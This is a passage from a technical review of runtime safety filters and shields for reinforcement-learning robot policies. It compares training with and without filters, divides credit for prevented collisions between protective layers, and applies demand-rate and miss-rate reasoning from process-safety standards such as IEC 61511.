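where d*h*/d*t* is the rate of change that the proposed action would cause. The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition. The rest measures how much the filter changed it, and falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows.

For the gripper that proposes 0.30 m/s when the limit is 0.20 m/s, the first part of the penalty is −0.10 and the rest, with σ = 0.5, is about −0.04. In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, so this proposal would reduce the reward by about 14 per step. Moving towards the goal adds at most 20 per step, so the penalty is large enough to matter.

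They tested the policies in 1,000 random two-dimensional environments with obstacles and walls:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no added reward term | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The filter-only policy did 12.7 points worse on its own than the policy that had never trained with a filter. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test environments, but it could still come from chance differences between training runs. The table doesn't report the spread across runs, and Hamilton and colleagues' identical groups differed by up to 27 points.

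Most of the benefit of training with both the filter and the reward term seems to come from the reward term. Without a filter at test time, the policy trained with both scored only 0.8 points higher than the one trained with the reward term alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Training with the filter may help more when motion is uncertain. With random disturbances added to the robot's velocity, the policy trained with both scored 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward term alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters if training happens on a real machine.

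These success rates measure how often a policy reached the goal, not how often it violated a constraint. Yang and colleagues describe failure as a collision, but the task also has a time limit, so it is unclear whether the filter-only policy's 61.3% failure rate consists entirely of collisions. The best policy's drop from 99.0% to 92.7% is small, but it means that failures rose from 10 to 73 per 1,000 environments.

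Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the reward term, then ran it without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed 30 cm steps that the ordinary policy stumbled on. These demonstrations show that a policy can retain what it learned behind a filter. They don't include a humanoid trained with the filter alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the reward term.

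### Removing a shield abruptly or gradually

Penalising a policy for blocked actions doesn't always stop it from depending on the filter. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained policies to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield estimated the risk of a collision within about 15 steps and removed risky moves from the policy's options. In some versions, the policy also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty as for losing the game. The policies then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it. The percentages show how much risk the training shield allowed before it blocked a move.

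| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, 1% risk allowed | 906 | 698 |
| Shield with penalty, 1% risk allowed | 919 | 776 |
| Shield with penalty, 50% risk allowed | 925 | 741 |

The four policies performed almost equally well with the shield on, but the policy trained without a shield won the most games when it was off. The penalty recovered less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early to be informative, because the shield penalised moves that might lead to a collision several steps later instead of the moves that caused one. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, since a snake can also lose because its opponent eats its apples first. But in tests during training, the shielded policies also generally collided more often once the shield was off.

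They had used a form of Q-learning, which in theory a filter shouldn't affect. But the theory requires the policy to try every move, and the policy never made the moves that the shield blocked, so it had to guess their value. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with a shield also needs one when it is deployed.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained policies that couldn't fully observe their surroundings, with a shield that blocked any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. The policies learned faster with the shield than without it, and remained safe after the researchers phased it out.

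The way each group removed the shield may explain the difference. Könighofer and colleagues switched theirs off all at once, while Carr and colleagues withdrew theirs gradually and describe the policy as learning to imitate the shield in the process. If training continues during the withdrawal, the policy sometimes executes an unsafe action and can learn from the result, which the shield had previously prevented. Some violations occur along the way, and Carr and colleagues suggest the method for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. These violations do little harm in simulation, but a real arm would break objects such as glasses while learning.

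### The case for training and deploying with one filter

Some dependence may not be a defect. A driver whose car has anti-lock brakes learns to press the pedal hard in an emergency, which could lock the wheels of a car without them. This isn't bad driving as long as the anti-lock brakes work. On this view, the policy and filter are one controller, and testing the policy alone means testing it under conditions in which it will never be used.

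Suppose the filter is valid, meaning that the actions it sends never lead to a violation, and that it is permanent and leaves every safe action unchanged. The policy then faces an ordinary MDP in which proposing *a* has the effects of *F*(*s*, *a*). It can still carry out any safe behaviour, but no unsafe behaviour. The highest reward it can earn with the filter therefore equals the highest reward that any safe policy could earn without one. Training behind the filter also causes no violations.

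Training without the filter can also leave a policy unprepared for its corrections, as it did with Huang and colleagues' robot arm. Hamilton and colleagues' results partly support training with the filter the policy will later run with. In 2D docking with one smallest-correction filter running, policies trained with that filter succeeded in 93–96% of episodes, compared with 61–68% for those trained without it. With the switching filter that simulates its backup, however, policies trained without a filter but penalised for violations did about as well as the best filter-trained ones.

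The argument is sound, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The filter is valid only if the sensors are accurate and the model of the robot and its surroundings is correct, and a policy that depends on the filter has little other protection when either is wrong. The filter must also stay the same, but an operator may change its settings, update its software or move the policy to another robot. Even a safe policy can fail after such a change. When Hamilton and colleagues added the filter that intervened on practically every step to policies that had docked in 80% of 3D episodes without one, success fell to 3%.

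Real filters also block some safe actions. The policy can then be optimal only among the actions the filter allows, and these may not include the best safe behaviour.

The argument also shows only that an optimal policy exists, not that training will find it. According to Krasowski and colleagues' survey, Sebastien Gros and colleagues found that Q-learning needs no change if it records proposed actions. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase reward, must account for the filter's correction. Hamilton and colleagues' failed PPO runs show how badly training can go when the recorded actions don't suit the algorithm.

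Even if every assumption holds, dependence may be avoidable without reducing task reward. Any optimal policy that relies on the filter can be changed to propose the actions the filter would have sent. The robot then moves exactly as before and earns the same reward, but the filter never intervenes. A penalty for interventions therefore doesn't lower the best achievable task reward, provided the policy can determine what the filter would do.

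That last condition fails when the filter has better information, as in the example where only the filter knows the exact distance to the glass. The policy must then either keep a larger margin and work more slowly, or rely on the filter. Designers can estimate how much independence reduces task success by training policies with and without the penalty and comparing their success with the filter on. In CBF-RL, success did not measurably drop, at 99.0% with the reward term and 98.8% without it. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking task, penalised policies scored 0.73 and unpenalised ones 0.92, but differences between training runs could account for that gap.

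## When several layers of protection act, how much of the risk comes from the policy?

Most robots have more than one protective layer, and two layers may each be enough to prevent the same collision. Suppose a policy moves a gripper at 0.5 m/s towards a conveyor belt half a metre away. The gripper would arrive after one second, just as a heavy box passes. A speed cap of 0.25 m/s would delay the gripper until the box has gone by. A safety filter that predicts the collision would also prevent it, by slowing the gripper to 0.2 m/s while the box is near. Removing either layer alone doesn't cause a collision, so an evaluator who switches off one layer at a time would credit neither with preventing it.

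### Dividing the credit

Running all four combinations reveals what the one-at-a-time test misses:

| Speed cap | Filter | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Yes |
| On | Off | No |
| Off | On | No |
| On | On | No |

Crediting each layer with what it achieves alone doesn't work either, because it counts two prevented collisions when there was only one. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both errors. It gives each layer the average of what that layer adds when the layers are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of the cap and the filter is switched on first prevents the collision and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

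The same calculation works for rates. Let *v*(*X*) be the number of violations that a set of layers *X* prevents, compared with having all the layers off. With two layers,

cap's credit = ½ *v*(cap) + ½ [*v*(cap and filter) − *v*(filter)].

Suppose 1,000 episodes produce 100 collisions with both layers off, 40 with only the cap on, 10 with only the filter on, and 5 with both on. Together, the layers prevent 95 collisions. The cap prevents 60 when added first and 95 − 90 = 5 when added after the filter, so its average credit is ½ × 60 + ½ × 5 = 32.5. The same calculation gives the filter 62.5. If each layer were credited only with the collisions that return when it alone is removed, the cap would get 5 and the filter 35, leaving 55 prevented collisions unassigned.

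These shares don't show whether the robot has a spare layer. Suppose the filter can stop the arm in time only if the cap has already slowed it, and the cap alone isn't enough. The Shapley value again gives each layer half, but now losing either one causes a collision. The four rates should therefore accompany the shares. Each added layer doubles the number of combinations, so five layers need 32.

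None of this credit belongs to the policy. The policy's contribution is the number of collisions that happen with the layers off. In the example, that number is 100 if the policy might be used on a robot without the cap, and 40 if the cap is a permanent part of the robot.

### The first layer in line

Philosophers call an outcome with two sufficient causes overdetermined. A standard example is a window hit by two stones at the same moment, either of which would have broken it. Under a simple test of causation, a stone broke the window only if the window would have stayed whole without that stone, so neither stone counts as a cause. Some theories of actual causation, which try to identify the causes of a particular event, change the test by first supposing that the other stone was not thrown. Under the changed test, both stones broke the window, and both the cap and the filter kept the gripper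 away from the box.

If two stones are thrown at a window and the second flies through the hole made by the first, most people would say the first broke the window. An intervention log similarly points to the layer that acts first, but the software's design determines the order. If the filter runs before the cap, it reduces a 0.5 m/s command to 0.2 m/s while the box is near, and the cap has nothing to change. If the cap runs first, it reduces the command to 0.25 m/s, the filter predicts no collision, and the log contains no intervention. The gripper misses the box either way. A log therefore identifies the layer that acted, but the robot might have been just as safe without it.

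### Violations that a filter causes

A filter can also turn a safe manoeuvre into a collision. Suppose the policy speeds up to cross the belt well before the box arrives. A filter that responds only to the shrinking gap between the gripper and the box might slow the arm halfway across, leaving it on the belt when the box comes. In Bolla's paired tests, a few episodes were safe without a filter and unsafe with one.

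Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied this kind of disruption in simulated delivery drones. Each episode had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, each drone's policy chose whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. With accurate satellite positioning, the policy avoided almost all near-collisions, defined as two drones coming within 100 m of each other. The researchers then added errors of up to 60 m in position and 2 m/s in speed, chosen to hide danger from the policy.

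The study compared two filters. Both first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. The action filter then checked the policy's chosen action against a control barrier function and replaced the action if it failed the check. The observation filter instead gave the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as input, then carried out whatever action the policy chose.

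The observation filter cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02 across the levels of error. The action filter made no measurable difference. Safety did not improve even on its most cautious setting, when it overrode up to 100% of the policy's choices.

The action filter's results depended on how much weight it gave to closing speed. For two drones heading straight at each other, its barrier function is

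*h* = *d*² − 100² − α*dv*,

where *d* is the distance in metres, *v* the closing speed in metres per second, and α a weight in seconds. The filter accepts an action if *h* one second later will be at least 0.8 times its current value. Suppose the drones are 300 m apart and closing at 20 m/s, with no positioning error. With α = 5, *h* is 50,000, and holding speed leaves it at 40,400, just above the required 40,000. With α = 20, *h* is already −40,000, and slowing down is the only choice that passes.

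A larger α made the action filter less effective. At 10 seconds, the near-collision rate approached the rate without a filter. Zongo and Wei report that the filter did worse than no filter at 20 seconds, although one figure caption describes the rate as close to the unfiltered one. They attribute this pattern to the filter's one-second horizon, which they say caused it to interrupt manoeuvres the policy had learned for resolving encounters over many steps.

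That explanation is plausible, but the totals can't confirm it because they don't separate the near-collisions that the filter prevented from those it caused. Paired runs would separate them, though slowing one drone also changes the later encounters of the drones around it. The result doesn't apply to every action filter. Zongo and Wei point out that they designed their barrier function by hand, added it after training, and could correct the policy only in coarse steps. They also note that an action filter, unlike an observation filter, can offer a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy.

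The observation filter may also have caused some near-collisions. When positioning was accurate, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, which Zongo and Wei attribute to unnecessary caution. Each condition had 100 episodes, so the counts were 2 and 8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time.

An observation filter, like a shield placed before the policy, never changes an action, so its intervention rate is always zero. To detect its effect, an evaluator has to record the observation before and after the filter and determine what action the policy would have proposed for each.

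### Assigning an observed violation

The following rule assigns a violation that occurred with every layer on. It uses a simulator and the log of actions.

1. Simulate the executed actions with the robot's normal tracking response. If the violation disappears, assign it to the controller.
2. Otherwise, rerun the episode from the same starting state with the filter off and everything else on. If the robot still breaks the same constraint with the same object, assign the violation to the policy and record that the filter missed it.
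3. If the violation disappears and the filter had chosen the action that led directly to it, assign it to the filter.
4. If the violation disappears but the policy had proposed that action itself, assign it to the interaction between policy and filter.

Step 3 applies to the arm that stops on the belt, because the filter slowed the arm and left it in the way of the box. Step 4 applies if a filter steers the gripper around a vase and towards a jug, and the policy then pushes the gripper into the jug, because a more careful policy would have avoided the jug.

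The reruns show what would have happened, but the labels also depend on conventions. Step 2 assigns the violation to the policy even though the filter was meant to stop it, and a filter developer could reasonably count the same event as a filter failure. Step 1 assigns the whole violation to the controller even if the policy left a margin of only 2 mm. The evaluator must also decide how many time steps before contact count as leading "directly" to it. The evaluator needs to fix these choices before the test and publish them with the results.

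If the policy chooses actions randomly, the evaluator needs several reruns and can divide responsibility for the violation according to the share of reruns with each result. A speed cap or any other limit needs a separate rerun with that limit off. If the violation disappears only when both the cap and the filter are off, the evaluator should attribute it to the two layers jointly.

### Demand rate and miss rate

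A rule for past violations doesn't show how many to expect in future. For that, an evaluator needs two quantities. A demand is an occasion on which a protective layer must act to prevent a violation, and the miss rate is the share of demands on which it fails. Then

remaining violation rate = demand rate × miss rate.

Engineers use the same formula for chemical plants and oil platforms. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) applies it to a valve that must open when gas pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as a second layer of protection. The target is less than one failure of the whole system in 10,000 years. To meet it, the valve can fail on at most 1 in 200 demands if there are 2 demands a year, and at most 1 in 2,000 if there are 20. Similarly, if a policy creates ten times as many demands, the filter's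 chance of missing each one must be a tenth as large to keep the risk the same.

Suppose one robot policy creates 2 demands per 1,000 episodes and another creates 200, and the filter misses 1 demand in 100. That leaves 0.02 and 2 violations per 1,000 episodes. In a test of 500 episodes, the expected numbers of violations are 0.01 and 1, so the first policy has about a 99% chance of finishing with none. The second has about a 37% chance, even though it creates 100 times as many demands.

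A test with no violations is also consistent with a wide range of violation rates. Gao and colleagues give the usual approximation that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 500 episodes, that limit is 6 violations per 1,000, three times the second policy's true rate. The test would need about 1,500 episodes to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of that policy's violations.

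Demands are easier to count than violations because they are a hundred times as common. Over the same 500 episodes, the evaluator would expect 1 demand from the first policy and 100 from the second. To count demands, the evaluator uses branch rollouts to count the violations that the filter prevented, then adds the violations that it missed. The number of raw interventions is not a substitute because many interventions are needless.

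When one layer misses a demand, that demand can pass to the next layer, as Britain's safety regulator, HSE, notes for industrial control systems. If the second policy's filter misses 2 demands per 1,000 episodes, those 2 pass to an emergency stop behind it. If the stop misses 1 in 10 of them, 0.2 violations per 1,000 episodes remain.

### When the policy and the filter fail together

The multiplication works only if the miss rate applies to the demands that the policy creates. Measuring it on those demands can take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1 demand in 100, an evaluator needs about 300 demands without a miss, and the more careful policy would take 150,000 episodes to produce that many. A clumsier policy or staged hazards would produce demands faster, but the filter may handle those demands better, so the measured miss rate could be too low.

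A policy and its filter can fail together because they share cameras. If neither detects a transparent glass, the policy moves towards it and the filter lets the motion through. The KNOWS filter also relies on the VLA's attention to identify the target object, so if the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the filter could exempt something it should protect. Gao and colleagues add that one out-of-date estimate of the robot's surroundings can cause errors in both planning and filtering, and that the failure of a shared processor or power supply can disable both.

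Suppose the filter misses 1 in 100 staged demands but 1 in 5 of the demands that occur in use, because many of those come from scenes unfamiliar to both components. The remaining violation rates rise from 0.02 to 0.4 per 1,000 episodes for the first policy and from 2 to 40 for the second. The first policy is still much safer, but the original calculation understated its risk by a factor of twenty. A 500-episode test of the first policy would show no violations about 82% of the time.

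Separate sensors help, but they don't make the layers' failures independent. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at several stages of training. A separate safety monitor triggered emergency braking using lidar, a laser range sensor that the network did not use. They recorded each version's crashes without the monitor, then replayed the same runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before impact. They call the share of crashes the monitor prevented its coverage, which is 1 minus the miss rate.

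The study found that further training of the driving network could reduce the monitor's coverage. The training could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network safer on its own. The study used a simple simulation and left out accidents caused by needless braking, so it shows that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is.

Violations can stay the same or rise even when training greatly reduces how often a policy needs the filter. Suppose a policy makes 200 demands on the filter, of which 190 are easy and 10 are hard. The filter never misses an easy demand but misses 1 in 5 hard ones, so it misses 2 overall, or 1 in 100. If training removes all the easy demands and none of the hard ones, the demand rate falls by 95%, but 2 violations remain and the miss rate rises to 1 in 5. If training also raises the number of hard demands to 20, total demands still fall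 from 200 to 20, but violations double to 4. An evaluator who kept using the old miss rate would predict 0.2 violations.

### Using the policy's confidence

The same correlation might help a filter decide when to be strict. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, propose a filter that becomes more conservative when the policy is less confident. The filter relies on their hypothesis that the policy is more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low, and that its confidence is also low where the filter's model is wrong.

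They tested the idea on a simulated race car. The policy had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and the test used three tracks with sharper corners, including right turns. At each step, the filter lets the car use up at most a fraction γ of its safety margin, so a smaller γ makes the filter stricter. If the margin is 1 m, γ = 0.08 requires at least 0.92 m after the next step, and γ = 0.55 requires at least 0.45 m. The new filter moves γ between these values. It measures confidence with a second neural network that was trained to reconstruct the policy's lidar scans and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones.

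The filter's model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. The researchers ran 60 laps per method with that friction, then lowered it to 0.6 without changing the filter's model:

| Filter | Crashes, normal friction | Crashes, low friction | Lap time, low friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | – |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.8 s |

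If each lap on which the unfiltered car would crash counts as one demand on the filter, low friction raised both the demand rate, from 75% to 100% of laps, and the permissive filter's miss rate, from zero to 10 in 60. Multiplying the new demand rate by the old miss rate of zero would have predicted no crashes.

The confidence-based filter had no crashes and was half a second per lap faster than the strict one. The confidence measure can't detect friction, though. Borquez and Fisac explain that it worked because the policy was unfamiliar with the same sharp corners where low friction made the filter's model wrong. On a familiar corner with a patch of ice, confidence would probably stay high, so the filter would stay permissive. The results on these tracks are consistent with the hypothesis, but they don't show that low confidence would coincide with the filter's errors elsewhere. The strict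 filter also completed every lap, so using confidence improved speed but not safety in this test.

### Recording demands in process safety

Process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have long recorded demands as well as accidents. The main international standard for their automatic safety systems is IEC 61511, which applies the more general IEC 61508 to process plants. Its first edition, IEC (2003), required operators to compare the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the risk assessment, and to monitor the causes of each demand and each false trip (a shutdown triggered by nothing dangerous). The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), has a separate clause on failures with a common cause.

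American practice also counts demands on safety systems even when the systems work. In testimony for the American Petroleum Institute (API), Keim described the four tiers of indicators in API's recommended practice RP 754. Tier 1 covers leaks and other releases of greater consequence, Tier 2 covers those of lesser consequence, Tier 3 covers "Challenges to Safety Systems", and Tier 4 covers management and operating discipline. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), counts a demand as a near miss whether the safety system worked or failed. A robot log that followed this practice would record a prevented collision as evidence about the policy as well as a success for the filter.

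The 2003 standard also did not allow a risk assessment to assume that an ordinary controller, one that did not itself meet the standard, failed dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A similar rule would suit learned policies. If a policy made no demands in 500 test episodes, the assessment would assume a rate of 6 per 1,000 episodes, the upper limit from the 3/*n* approximation, instead of zero.

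Other parts of the practice fit robots less well. A plant's safety system usually acts when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set point, so demands are easy to identify. A robot filter can intervene when no violation was coming, so identifying real demands requires a rerun. Robots also create demands far more often than plants do. Lundteigen and colleagues explain that IEC 61511 treats up to one demand a year as low demand and more than one as high demand. A robot that runs 100 episodes a day with the second policy would create 20 demands a day. A filter that constantly keeps a robot within its limits may be closer to the standard's third category, continuous operation.

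The category affects which reliability measure engineers use. For low demand, they use the probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to the miss rate. For continuous operation, they use dangerous failures per hour. For high demand, the standard allows either and gives no guidance on choosing. In the calculations that Lundteigen and colleagues present, the hourly limit does not change with the demand rate. An evaluator who used that limit for a robot filter would lose the demand rate, which distinguishes a careful policy from a dangerous one.

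The usual calculations also rely on failure rates for sensors, processors and valves, which wear out or break fairly predictably. A working filter that fails to detect a transparent glass will fail in the same way next time. IEC calls this a systematic failure and notes that statistics generally can't predict such failures. A filter's miss rate therefore has to come from tests in representative scenes, and may not apply in another workplace. CCPS considers Tier 3 figures too site-specific for comparing companies, so robot demand rates are probably most useful for comparing policies on the same tasks with the same filter, or for tracking one robot over time.

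### When the policy's risk matters most

The argument that a policy may safely depend on its filter assumes that the filter is valid and permanent. If it is, a high demand rate may do little harm. The demand rate matters much more when the miss rate could rise, because the same rise causes a hundred times as many extra violations with the second policy as with the first.

If a filter update raises only the miss rate, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the first policy's violations rise from 0.02 to 0.1 per 1,000 episodes and the second's from 2 to 10. A new robot can change both the demand rate and the miss rate, since an arm with a different reach or slower brakes may create new demands and give the filter less time to respond. The old demand rate is then only a starting estimate, and the policy needs another test with the filter off, in simulation or with soft obstacles.

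For a hazard that the filter doesn't cover, the miss rate is 100%, so every unsafe proposal reaches the robot unless another layer stops it. Several of the filters tested on SafeLIBERO protect the gripper but not the forearm, and a collision filter doesn't stop a robot from tipping a full cup. A low demand rate for gripper collisions is weak evidence about these other hazards, so the evaluator has to count demands separately for each constraint, including those that no filter enforces.
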